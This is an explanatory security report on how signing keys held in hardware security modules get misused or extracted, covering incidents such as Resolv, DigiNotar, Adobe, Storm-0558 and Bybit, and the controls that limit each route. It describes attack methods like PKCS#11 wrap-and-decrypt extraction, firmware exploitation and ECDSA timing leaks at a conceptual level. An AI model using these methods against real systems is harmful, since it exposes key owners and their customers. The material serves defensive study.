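The attackers minted 50 million USR at 02:21 UTC and another 30 million at 03:41, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv's $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack*, which is also the source for the later times. For each mint, they deposited only 100,000 USDC, another dollar-linked token, according to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, an anonymous account of the incident. They sold much of the new USR for about $25 million in the cryptocurrency ether. Resolv's logs showed them still active at 05:15. Resolv paused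 its contracts at 05:16 and cut off the attackers' cloud access at 05:30.

Live Bitcoin News reports that Resolv's monitoring caught the first false mint in real time, while Index.vn says the alert came within about an hour. Either way, Resolv had a warning before the second mint. Minting required only one key, but pausing the contracts required approval from several people, and Rekt attributes much of the roughly three-hour delay to collecting their signatures. Rekt also cites an estimate by the auditing firm QuillAudits that monitoring with an automatic pause could have limited the loss to about $8 million.

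It is harder to establish whether the attackers copied the key or used it in place, because early descriptions suggested theft. In its first notice, reproduced in CryptoNewz's *Resolv stablecoin crashes 70% as attacker extracts $25 million in ETH* (2026), Resolv blamed a "compromised private key". *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, by another security company, CertiK, similarly describes an attacker who "gained access to a private key". Both phrases could mean either a copied key or permission to use one.

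The post-mortem suggests that the attacker used the key inside the hardware rather than copying it. Someone with a copy would not have needed to change the key's access policy, which controls only who may send requests to the cloud service. The repeated failed attempts to gain signing rights also fit this explanation. None of these accounts explicitly rules out copying, so this explanation is likelier but not established.

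If the key stayed in the hardware, the attackers could not sign anything more once Resolv cut off their cloud access. But that would have done little to limit the loss, because two signatures had already created 80 million USR, and the pause 14 minutes before that cutoff would have stopped further minting even if the attackers had held a copy of the key. Resolv later destroyed or blocked about 46 million of the false tokens, though it could not undo the sales.

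### The four cases compared

| Case | Attacker's position | Known false signatures | How the misuse came to light | Evidence that the key stayed in hardware | What the hardware prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, 2008 | Not established | Altered OpenSSH packages | Not established | A reader's comment that the key was in a token | Not established |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Administrator rights on all eight certificate servers | At least 531 certificates | A repaired routine test found a mismatch with office records | The HSM's design, and the intruder's return for more certificates | Use of the CCV key, whose card was reportedly in a vault |
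| Adobe, 2012 | A build server allowed to request signatures | Three files, making up two utilities | Adobe received the signed files | Adobe's statement after its own investigation | New signatures after Adobe shut down the signing system |
| Resolv, 2026 | A cloud role that could change the key's access policy | Two mints, totalling 80 million USR | Monitoring of transactions | The attackers had to grant themselves signing rights | Probably new signatures after Resolv cut off cloud access |

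At DigiNotar, Adobe and Resolv, people discovered the misuse through its effects. None of the accounts attributes the discovery to a record kept by the HSM or the cloud key service. The time from the first known false signature to discovery was nine days at DigiNotar, at most 64 days at Adobe and about an hour or less at Resolv. These delays fit Focardi and Luccio's expectation that owners eventually notice continued misuse of an HSM, but they support it only weakly because the table cannot include misuse that nobody noticed.

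The cases are unrepresentative in other ways too. DigiNotar's break-in is well documented because the Dutch government depended on the company's certificates and published the findings. Resolv's false mints were visible on a public blockchain within minutes. Adobe learned of its break-in from files that came from a single source, and might have taken much longer without them. A company that finds one false signature on its own may never announce it. Attacks that failed because a key was inactive or out of reach rarely make the news, so the published cases may also understate how much the hardware helps. They show that misuse can happen from several positions, but not how often it happens or which position attackers use most.

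## Can the key itself be taken out over the network?

At DigiNotar, Adobe and Resolv, the keys seem to have stayed in the hardware, but the intruders could get what they wanted by sending requests, so they had little reason to attack the module. An attacker who does want the key can try to get it without taking the device. Some combinations of the module's commands may reveal the key, or a firmware flaw may let the attacker run code inside the module. The content and timing of the module's replies may also leak the key, and the owner may have left a copy somewhere else.

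### Commands that undo each other

Owners sometimes need to move a key from one HSM to another. PKCS#11 has a "wrap" command, which encrypts the key with another key so that it can leave the module as ciphertext, and an "unwrap" command, which imports it into the second HSM. Clulow's *On the Security of PKCS #11* (2003) showed that wrapping becomes dangerous when the wrapping key is also used for another purpose.

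Let S be the secret key the attacker wants and K the wrapping key. Wrapping produces

T = Encrypt(K, S).

T is harmless as long as K never leaves the module and only unwraps keys. But if K may also decrypt ordinary data, a program can submit T as if it were ordinary data, and the module returns

Decrypt(K, T) = S

in readable form. Both commands are legitimate, and the module has no way to recognise that this particular ciphertext contains a key.

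The version of the standard that Clulow studied let users set the "wrap" and "decrypt" permissions independently, so one key could have both. Giving a new key only one of them doesn't solve the problem, because a program might change the permissions later, or import the same wrapped key twice with different permissions, since the wrapped key carries no record of them. Clulow also found that the module would wrap a key under any public key a caller supplied, including one whose private half the attacker holds.

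All these attacks need a logged-in session and a target key that the module allows to be exported. Marking the key "sensitive" doesn't prevent them, because that forbids only export in readable form. The key must also be "unextractable" to prevent them, so OASIS's assurance about "sensitive" keys is too strong for keys that can be exported in encrypted form.

Clulow did find two attacks that work on unextractable keys. They use a command that makes a new key by combining an existing one with known data. A key for the old DES cipher has 56 bits, so trying keys one by one takes 2⁵⁵ attempts on average. An attacker who has the module make 2¹⁶ related keys and encrypt the same text with each needs to hit only one of them, which takes about

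2⁵⁵ / 2¹⁶ = 2³⁹ attempts.

Clulow cites a machine built around a $1,000 circuit board that could do this in 22 hours. However, the command works on the secret keys of symmetric ciphers, not on the private keys used for RSA or ECDSA signatures. Marking a signing key "unextractable" blocks every attack in the paper that would reveal it through wrapping.

### The tokens that researchers tested in 2010

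Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, checked whether real products had these weaknesses. Their tool, Tookan, sends commands to a device to learn which functions it supports and builds a mathematical model of them. A program called a model checker then searches systematically through possible sequences of steps for one that reveals a protected key. Tookan tries any such sequence on the device itself and reports only the attacks that work.

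Of 17 commercial tokens, 9 were vulnerable and the other 8 had severely restricted functions. According to the project's page on secgroup, the site of a research group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to attack. The rest were safe because they lacked that function. Almost all the tokens also let a user import an unencrypted key. An attacker could import a wrapping key of their choosing and have the device wrap a sensitive key with it.

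Many of the failures were cruder than anything Clulow had described. The page's later results cover 18 hardware devices, 10 of them vulnerable. On six of those ten, the first attack Tookan found was simply to request the value of a "sensitive" key, which the device returned. Another device did the same with "unextractable" keys. On the other three, the first attack combined wrapping and decrypting. These markings protect a key only if the device enforces them, so an owner has to test whether it does.

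The researchers also built CryptokiX, a software token with three optional repairs. One prevents a key from having conflicting permissions, such as "wrap" and "decrypt". Another makes permissions "sticky", so nobody can remove one to add its opposite. The third changes the format of wrapped keys. In tests reported by secgroup, each repair blocked only one of three attacks, so a secure token needed all three. Bortolozzo and colleagues also published a secure configuration that needs no new cryptographic functions, so a manufacturer could adopt it without changing the standard.

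These were USB tokens and smartcards, not network HSMs. The closest to one was a software simulator of an HSM, which was vulnerable. The study is also 16 years old. Later versions of PKCS#11 let an owner require that a given key be exported only with a wrapping key approved by the Security Officer, which answers Clulow's objection about unknown public keys. But old functions remain for compatibility. Bedrune and Campana's slides for *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* cite a 2015 case in which the manufacturer SafeNet had enabled by default a weak mechanism that allowed key extraction.

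### Running code inside the module

Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana presented those slides in August 2019 at Black Hat, a security conference. They worked for Ledger, which makes devices for storing crypto-assets. They had audited an HSM from a major manufacturer, a server card certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 3. They assumed an attacker who controls the server and can send commands to the card but knows none of its PINs.

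The card let its owner load custom code, and the researchers used this to inspect their own test device. It ran a 2009 version of Linux, gave every process full administrative rights, and had none of the usual defences against memory errors. They then sent the card large numbers of randomly altered commands (fuzzing), concentrating on those it accepts before anyone logs in. According to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), a blog post about the talk, this turned up about 14 flaws. One let the researchers run their own code on the card without logging in.

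Running code inside the card gave the researchers every secret on it, because the card encrypted the secrets of all its partitions with a single key that such code could read. If two teams had shared the card, a break-in through one team's server would have exposed the other team's keys. The researchers also found a way to install firmware that the manufacturer had not signed. They used it to plant a back door that survived later updates and made the card's random numbers predictable. An attacker could therefore also work out keys that the owner created afterwards.

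CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the computer security team of the EU institutions, reports that the manufacturer Gemalto identified the product as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2 and patched it. PSE2 is the model's network appliance, but the researchers had demonstrated the attack only on the card, and they left open in their last slides whether it works against network HSMs. Someone who can only send requests to an appliance from another computer may not be able to deliver the malformed commands. But if the owner puts a card in a networked signing server, an intruder who takes over that server from the internet has the access the researchers assumed.

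Bedrune and Campana warned that an attacker could undo the patch by reinstalling the old firmware, then use the flaws again. CERT-EU noted that an update would not remove a back door already in place. It thought it plausible that HSMs in use contained similar back doors, though it cited no example.

It is hard to say how far this result applies to other products. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, claimed that Entrust's nShield modules resist the attack because they refuse older firmware, isolate customers' code from the core and lack the function that contained some of the faults. Surdhar was Entrust's chief security officer and was reassuring customers about a competitor's failure, so the claim describes the modules' design and is not an independent test. Aumasson warns that HSMs may lack the standard defences against memory errors and may offer no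 way to verify remotely which software they are running.

Ledger argued that its findings concerned implementation faults and did not call HSMs themselves into question. It had a stake in that view because its own custody service relied on HSMs. Ledger (2022) disclosed a flaw in its own HSM firmware that an outside tester had found and nobody had exploited. The flaw would have let a highly privileged attacker perform operations on the hardware, which is misuse rather than key extraction.

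### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent set of disclosures concerns Entrust's nShield network appliances. Each appliance is a server with the HSM on a card inside it. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) explains that penetration testers got into the server through a USB port on the front panel. According to Entrust, the testers did not reach the card or its keys, the attack requires physical access, and no customer had reported such an attack. A software update blocks this method.

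Public databases listed the individual flaws in December 2025. Most of them need someone standing at the machine:

- Intruder's *HSM vulnerabilities*, a list kept by a security company, describes an attacker who gets past the tamper label, opens the case without leaving evidence and connects to a debugging socket.
- NVD's *CVE-2025-59694*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also specifies a "physically proximate" attacker. It lists firmware versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 as the first repaired ones in their series.

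GCVE's *GHSA-w5fv-rcj5-pmj9* (2025) instead describes a user with full administrative rights on the appliance's operating system, who can alter the firmware of the board that manages the chassis. In principle, an intruder might gain such rights remotely through some other flaw. The intruder would then have lasting access to the server that handles requests and might be able to misuse the key, but the key would still be on the card.

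Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws can be exploited remotely. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59703* lists a score of 9.1 out of 10 and "network" as the route of attack, but exploiting the flaw requires removing the label and every screw from the case.

Two other disclosed flaws can be exploited without opening a case, but neither amounts to taking a signing key out of an HSM over the network. Intruder lists an October 2025 flaw in the software of F5's rSeries network appliances that lets an attacker logged in with high privileges read "sensitive" information about the built-in HSM. Intruder does not specify that this includes keys. Utimaco (2026), another HSM manufacturer, reports that a memory error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, affects its ESKM v8, a server that manages keys for other systems. An attacker can trigger the error before logging in, though Utimaco knew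 of no exploitation as of 9 March 2026. The flaw is still a concern for owners of networked HSMs, because those modules often run the same public libraries.

### Reading a key from the replies

A module can leak a key through its error messages even if it follows every rule. Encryption often adds padding to the data, which is filler in a fixed pattern. Suppose an attacker has a wrapped key, alters the ciphertext slightly and asks the module to unwrap it. If the module reports whether the padding is valid, each reply reveals a little about the original key, and enough altered copies reveal all of it. Daniel Bleichenbacher published the best-known attack of this kind, against RSA encryption, in 1998. The attacker needs only the unwrap command, so forbidding "wrap" and "decrypt" on the same key does not prevent the attack.

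The attack needs a ciphertext, and there is none if the signing key has never left the module in wrapped form. However, if an RSA key may both decrypt and sign, the same method can produce signatures with it even though the key stays inside the module.

Timing is a more direct threat to a signing key. For each ECDSA signature, the module picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

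where h is the number obtained from the digest, d is the private key, n is a public constant and r is a value that k determines. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learned k for a single signature could rearrange the equation and get the key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

Some devices finish signing slightly sooner when k is a small number. A requester who times thousands of signatures can pick out the fast ones and estimate how large k was in each. Mathematical methods can combine these estimates to recover d. An intruder on build-17, who should only have been able to request signatures, would then have the key itself.

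In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Daniel Moghimi and colleagues recovered a VPN server's private key over a network by timing about 45,000 connections. The key was held in a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys for a single computer. Collecting 45,000 signatures takes 31 days at one extra request a minute, or 45 seconds at 1,000 a second. A TPM is not an HSM, and a signing service that queues requests or scans files adds delays that blur the measurements. Still, the result shows that a network does not completely block timing attacks.

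EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published in 2024, also exploits the way a chip handles k, but it requires physical access to the device. Roche extracted an ECDSA key from a YubiKey, a small USB security key, by opening it and holding a probe close to the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions. The recording shows separate steps within one calculation. A remote attacker can see only when the finished reply arrives, and that time combines the duration of all the steps with delays on the server and the network. EUCLEAK therefore matters for a stolen token but is not evidence that someone could extract the same key remotely. To show that, a researcher would have to recover the key from the reply times alone.

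### Copies outside the module

A key is easiest to steal when copies of it exist outside the HSM. A company that buys an HSM may import the key it has been using for years, because customers' computers already trust it. Copies may remain on the old build server and in its backups, and an intruder who finds one can sign with it without using the HSM.

PKCS#11 lets an owner check for part of this problem. Besides its current markings, a key has two properties that describe its past, "always sensitive" and "never extractable". A correctly working module sets both to false for a key that came from outside. If a supposedly protected signing key shows false, someone may have a copy, and marking the key "unextractable" now will not remove that copy. The remedy is to create a new key inside the module and move customers to it.

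A key created inside an HSM still needs a backup, because otherwise it is lost if the module breaks. Aumasson recommends reliable, tested backups but leaves open whether to use the manufacturer's cloning function. Copying the key directly to a second HSM keeps it in hardware. The backup can also be an encrypted file, which is only as safe as the key that decrypts it. An intruder who copies the file can't use it if the decryption key is on smartcards in a safe, but if the file's password is on the same server, the intruder can take both and decrypt the backup elsewhere without sending another request to the HSM.

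Stolen administrator credentials can also let an attacker extract a key rather than only misuse it. On the card that Bedrune and Campana tested, an administrator could load custom code that could read every stored secret. The researchers explicitly did not count this feature as a vulnerability, and an attacker with the administrator's login would have needed none of the 14 flaws. The same login would give an attacker less access on a module that isolates customers' code or accepts none. Administrators may also be able to restore a backup onto another module, which would let a thief with a compatible device and the right credentials make a working copy of the key.

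### Settings that close each route

| Route | What a remote attacker needs | What closes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | A login and an exportable key | Mark the signing key "sensitive" and "unextractable", allow it only to sign, and disable unused functions | A module that ignores its own markings |
| Firmware | Control of the host or an administrator's login, and usually an unpatched flaw | Install updates, block a return to old versions, and restrict who can load code | Flaws that nobody has reported |
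| Replies | Thousands of replies, with precise timings or telling error messages | Install updates, disable old padding schemes, and limit the number of requests | Small timing differences that nobody has measured |
| Copies | An old key file, a backup and its key, or an administrator's login | Create the key inside, back it up only to hardware, and keep backup and administrator credentials offline | Copies made before the owner took these steps |

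The owner has the most control over commands and copies. Aumasson suggests custom code that checks the markings of every key and stops the module if they are too permissive, though that code may have its own flaws. Customers of cloud services cannot load such code and depend on the provider for most of the items in the table. Every owner depends on the manufacturer for firmware.

### Extraction compared with misuse

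For a key that the owner created inside an up-to-date module and marked "unextractable", extraction over the network is probably much less likely than misuse, mainly because almost every route to the key requires access that already lets the attacker misuse it. An attacker must be a logged-in user to combine commands, a requester to time signatures, and an administrator to load code. Bedrune and Campana's attack needed no login, but an intruder who controls the host of an automated signing service can usually read the PIN there anyway. Someone who wants a signature on one doctored installer can get it with a single request, so they have no reason to spend weeks looking for a firmware flaw.

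An attacker who expects the owner to cut off access has more reason to try to extract the key, since a copy would still work afterwards. A patient, well-funded group might find it worth buying the same model of HSM and studying it in private, as Ledger's team did. Old modules, imported keys and careless backups can also make stealing the key more attractive, because copying a forgotten file may be easier than sending a false signing request.

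The public evidence supports this ranking but not a numerical estimate. None of the research or disclosures described above reports that an intruder extracted a signing key from an HSM during a real break-in. That absence is weak evidence, because victims may never learn how the false signatures were made.

Independent testing is also scarce because, as Ledger observes, HSMs are expensive and kept in secure locations. The firmware evidence here comes mainly from manufacturers' accounts of their own products and from one audit, which extracted every key from the card it tested.

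## Which controls limit what a compromised computer can get signed?

An intruder can usually misuse a key more easily than steal it, so the owner needs rules about when the key may be used. A rule restrains only intruders who cannot change it. If the signing service allows build-17 five signatures a day, an intruder on build-17 can get only those five, but an intruder who controls the service can delete the rule. The protection each control gives therefore depends on which computer enforces it and what information that computer has about the file.

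### Keeping the key offline

An owner can keep the HSM switched off in a safe and never connect it to a network. When a signature is due, several people meet for a signing ceremony. They follow a written script in front of witnesses, activate the key with smartcards held by different people, sign the items on the list and lock everything away again. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, holds such a ceremony about four times a year.

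While the module is in the safe, a remote intruder cannot get anything signed from any of the four positions. The closest thing to a real-world test is DigiNotar's CCV key, which the intruder apparently could not use because its card was in a vault. But a signing ceremony does not help if someone altered the file beforehand. If the participants bring the installer on a drive from build-17 and compare it with a digest that build-17 printed, they are still blind signing, even with witnesses present. They need a digest from a computer that the intruder does not control.

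A company that releases software frequently typically uses its offline key only to certify other keys. The offline key might sign a one-year certificate for a release key, which is kept in a networked HSM and signs the releases. An intruder can still misuse the release key, but the company can revoke its certificate and certify a new key, while customers' computers continue to trust the same offline key.

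### Separate keys for each product and stage

The company can also use separate keys for the installer, the driver and the test builds, and let build-17 use only the installer key. Customers' computers don't need to trust the test key, so a signature on a nightly test build wouldn't help an outsider get software accepted on them. Separate keys also reduce the clean-up, because the company can withdraw one key without invalidating the other products' signatures.

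Using separate keys limits what an intruder on the signing service or its host can get signed only if the keys also have separate partitions, logins and hosts. The computers that check signatures must also reject any signature made with a key outside its intended use, which some of Microsoft's failed to do in 2023.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, describes how intruders read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary, in May and June 2023. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several sources link it to China. Microsoft's email service admits a user who presents a token, which is a signed statement of who the user is. The intruders had a Microsoft key for signing tokens, so they could make a token for any user.

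That key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list but had not adequately updated its token-checking software to tell the two apart, so the consumer key also opened government and business mailboxes. The board concluded that without this error, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer.

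Microsoft had also kept the key too long, having created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a large outage, and had no alarm for overdue keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends replacing keys automatically, for instance every month, and limiting each key to a single customer where possible. If keys are replaced often, verifiers stop accepting a stolen key sooner. Frequent replacement does little against an intruder who controls the signing service, because the intruder can get signatures from the new key.

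### How did Storm-0558 get the key?

Nobody has publicly established how the intruders obtained the signing key. They evidently had a copy, because the tokens had not come from Microsoft's identity system and Microsoft later obtained the malware that had signed them. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program fails. According to this explanation, the dump dated from April 2021 and ended up in a debugging environment, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's account.

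By November Microsoft had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected its public statement only on 12 March 2024. Its leading hypothesis then was that operational errors had let key material leave the secure signing environment, but the board found no evidence or logs to support that hypothesis. BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* also describes the key's route out as unknown in the public record.

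The crash-dump theory can only be true if the key was at some point in a server's memory, where ordinary software could copy it. The theft is therefore not a known case of extraction from an HSM.

### Attesting the machine that asks

Microsoft responded first by having its identity systems generate, store and automatically replace token-signing keys in a managed HSM service, according to its September progress report, *Securing our future* (2024). That makes a key harder to copy, but attackers can still target the servers that request signatures from the HSM. By April 2025, according to *Securing our future* (2025), the company had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the service for Entra ID, its identity system for organisations.

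A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and many can share one physical server. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory so that the server's other software and its administrators cannot read it. The processor can also provide machine attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which software a computer is running. An HSM's owner can demand this evidence before a machine gets the login. On a computer with a trusted platform module, the procedure is roughly as follows:

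1. As the computer starts, it hashes each component before running it, and the chip adds the result to a register R by computing R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)), where ‖ means joining two strings together.
2. The verifier, a separate computer that judges the evidence, sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with a key that never leaves it and that its manufacturer has certified.
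4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the value with a list of approved ones, and only then releases the HSM's login or opens the connection.

Changing a single byte of a measured component changes the register's final value. Software that loads later cannot restore the approved value, because that would require reversing the hash function. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing earlier evidence.

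If the owner ties the login to this check, a PIN stolen from the host won't work from the intruder's own computer. If an intruder replaces the signing program on disk, the host fails the check at its next start. At Adobe, an automatic check at each connection might have kept out the misconfigured build server if it had measured the faulty settings.

Attestation does not detect an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software while it is running, since the register still holds the approved value. It also does not help if build-17 runs the right compiler on doctored source code. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, make attestation one of the necessary conditions for a signature but never treat it as sufficient. They note that an intruder may break in between the check and the signing, however fresh the evidence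 is.

Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that, by November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID used confidential computing. Microsoft had also split many types of key into narrower ones and restricted code-signing access almost entirely to production identities. Its July 2026 announcement, *Securing our future*, has no newer figure for the signing machines.

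These figures measure how widely Microsoft has deployed the controls, not how many attacks they have stopped. *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, as saying in April 2025 that the changes help against the routes "that we suspect the actor used". Nobody has identified the actual route, so nobody can show that the changes closed it. They are still reasonable because they address both copying the key and taking over the computer that uses it.

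The same design may not suit smaller owners, or even every large one. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales and emphasized isolating keys.

### Limits on number and time

Suppose the company releases three installers a day, and the signing service refuses any request from build-17 after the fifth that day. The malware that sent one extra request a minute collected 17,280 signatures in 12 days. Under the limit, build-17 could get at most 60 in that time, and the company's own releases would need 36 of them, leaving 24 for the intruder. If the intruder took more than two a day, a genuine release would fail and somebody would look into it.

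A time window also limits the number of signatures. If the key can sign only from 14:00 to 16:00 on Tuesdays, then 12 days contain at most two windows, and the same malware gets at most 2 × 120 = 240 signatures. The window also restricts signing to a time when staff are at their desks.

Neither limit stops an attacker from getting a back door signed, because that takes only one signature. A limit must also allow for the busiest legitimate day, so if a pipeline signs 2,000 test builds a day, its key needs a daily limit of at least 2,000. This is another reason to give test builds their own key, since other keys can then have lower limits.

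Limits do more good when each signature moves a known amount of money. Syed and colleagues propose a budget for an exchange's withdrawals. If U is the amount already charged in the current period, x the new request and B the budget, the request may go ahead only if

U + x ≤ B.

Checking a request against the budget and recording the amount as spent must happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise, with a budget of 100 and 90 spent, two simultaneous requests for 10 could both be checked against the figure 90 and approved, for a total of 110. The paper's test program received 64 simultaneous requests in each of 20 trials and never exceeded its budget of 100 units. When the researchers deliberately compromised the component that authenticates customers' instructions, malicious requests got through but stayed within the budget. The test used made-up records, with no HSM and no real blockchain,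 so it supports the accounting logic but provides little evidence of how a working exchange would fare.

A careless design can undo the signing limit. If the budget renews every hour, losses can keep accumulating. The total doubles if two regions each get the full limit, or if two identical HSMs each keep their own counter. Restoring an old copy of the server's disk must not bring back old rules.

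Syed and colleagues wrote in response to an attack on the crypto exchange Binance that began on 29 October 2026. They report that Binance estimated its loss at about $6.3 billion and had found no evidence of leaked private keys. These statements were preliminary, but if they hold up, this was misuse on a far larger scale than at Resolv. The paper does not claim its design would have prevented the theft.

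### Rules that run inside the module

A rule in custom code inside the HSM also binds an intruder who controls the signing service, as long as the intruder cannot change that code. Suppose the owner stores the public keys of five approvers in the module, along with a program that handles each request in four steps:

1. It receives the digest together with approvals, each of which is an approver's signature on that digest.
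2. It verifies the approvals and counts how many different people gave them.
3. It checks how many signatures the key has already made that day.
4. If at least three approvals are valid and the day's limit is not used up, it signs and raises the count.

An intruder who controls the signing service, or who has stolen the PIN from the host, now also needs approvals from three people. This requirement protects the key only if the key cannot sign in any other way. If the ordinary C_Sign call still works with the key, an intruder with the PIN can use that call to bypass the program.

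An administrator who is allowed to load new code can replace the rule, so loading code needs its own quorum and credentials that the owner keeps offline. The program may also have flaws that put the key at risk.

The module can check a payment more thoroughly than it can check a program, because a payment has an amount and a recipient that software can compare with a rule. The signers in Syed and colleagues' design compute the digest themselves from the transaction's bytes and reject any digest sent without those bytes. A cap on each mint would have blocked the first fraudulent mint at Resolv, which created 500 times as many tokens as the attackers had deposited, provided the cap was stored where the attackers' cloud role could not change it.

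An installer has no field that shows whether it contains a back door. When signing software, code inside the module can check only who approved the digest, so someone outside the module must have good grounds for approving it.

### A second build on another machine

An independent rebuild can provide those grounds. Build-17 compiles the installer and submits its digest. A second machine, which other people administer, fetches the same version of the source code, compiles it separately and sends its own signed digest directly to the signing service. The service passes the request to the HSM only if

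H(installer from build-17) = H(installer from the second machine).

If an intruder on build-17 adds a back door during the build, the digest of the output will differ from the digest a second machine gets by building the same source code. The two malicious utilities at Adobe would have failed this comparison, because a second machine could not have produced them from an Adobe product's source code.

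The comparison requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible at first. For example, the compiler may write the current time into the program or include files in whatever order the disk returns them. Engineers have to remove all these differences, because people will soon ignore or switch off a check that fails every day for harmless reasons.

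Comparing builds from two machines does not reveal a back door that an intruder added through the source code, or through a compiler or library that both machines download, because both builds then contain it. An intruder who controls the signing service can skip the comparison, unless code inside the HSM verifies the second machine's signed digest.

### Splitting the key among several machines

With threshold signatures, no single machine holds the whole key. Any group of at least a set number of machines can sign together, but a smaller group can neither sign nor work out the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies one such method for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes EdDSA.

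A Schnorr signer picks a fresh secret number k and computes

z = k + c·d,

where d is the private key and c is a number that depends on the message and on a public value derived from k. Because the formula only adds and multiplies, several machines can each compute a part of z. Here is a toy version in which d is 7 and any two of three machines can sign. Real systems do the same arithmetic modulo a very large prime.

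The owner hides the key in the straight line f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is d. The machines receive one point each: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Many lines pass through any one point, so a single machine learns nothing about d. Two points determine the line, and with it the key:

2·f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 13 = 7.

To sign, machines 1 and 2 do not reveal their points to each other. Each picks its own secret number, k₁ or k₂, and they exchange public values derived from these, from which both compute c. Then they calculate

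z₁ = k₁ + 2·10·c and z₂ = k₂ − 13·c.

Adding the two gives

z₁ + z₂ = (k₁ + k₂) + 7c,

which is an ordinary signature with the key 7 and k = k₁ + k₂. Customers' computers verify it as usual and need not know that two machines made it. FROST follows this pattern in two rounds and adds protection against participants who choose their numbers dishonestly.

An intruder who takes over one host, or steals the administrator's account for one module, gets only one key share and cannot sign with it. But the machines will still jointly sign a doctored installer if build-17 submits it and none of them checks it. Syed and colleagues warn that a quorum can endorse a malicious request if every participant trusts the same compromised approval service. They therefore require every group able to sign to include at least one honest participant that checks requests for itself. For instance, one machine could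 verify the independent rebuild and another the human approvals. If one administrator's password opens both machines, an intruder needs to break into only that account.

### Five approvers and one display

The value of quorum approval also depends on whether the approvers can fail separately. Suppose a signature needs three of five approvers, and an intruder has compromised each of them, independently, with probability 0.1. The chance that at least three are compromised is

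10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856.

This is less than a tenth of the risk of relying on one approver. Now suppose that all five read the details of the request on the same web page, and that an intruder controls the page with probability 0.05. If a false page deceives everyone, the risk becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856 ≈ 0.058,

nearly seven times as high. Adding approvers hardly helps. Even if all five had to agree, the risk would still be just over 0.05, because the page alone contributes that much. Halving the risk of a false page to 0.025 would bring the total down to about 0.033.

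The theft from the crypto exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 followed this pattern. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency ether in a cold wallet, meaning that the signing keys stayed offline. The wallet was a smart contract that required three signers, who used a web interface from a company called Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the thieves had got into the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and changed the interface's code. The altered script behaved normally for everyone else. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, it did the following:

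1. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction.
2. It replaced the genuine details with an instruction that would hand control of the wallet to the thieves.
3. It sent the false instruction to the signer's own wallet device or program for signature.
4. It put the genuine details back on the record that the other signers would see, and kept the signature on the false instruction.

The thieves then submitted the signed instruction themselves and took assets worth more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

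The signers used hardware wallets, small devices that hold a key and require confirmation before signing. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) argues for such a device with its own display, so that a user can compare that display with what a compromised computer shows. At Bybit, the devices received the false instruction, and the script could not control their screens. But Rivas and colleagues show that, depending on the model, the screen displayed either no readable details or technical fields with a long string of hexadecimal digits.

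The most telling change was a field going from 0 to 1, which made the wallet run outside code with the wallet's own authority. Even that was ambiguous, because Bybit had made a legitimate transfer of the same type that January. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said he had not checked the data on his device.

The three approvals were genuine, but the people who gave them all relied on the same web page. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that auditors had examined the wallet's contract but not the approval interface. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler contract, able only to make transfers, could have given the signers a readable message. They also think an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft without anyone having to read hexadecimal.

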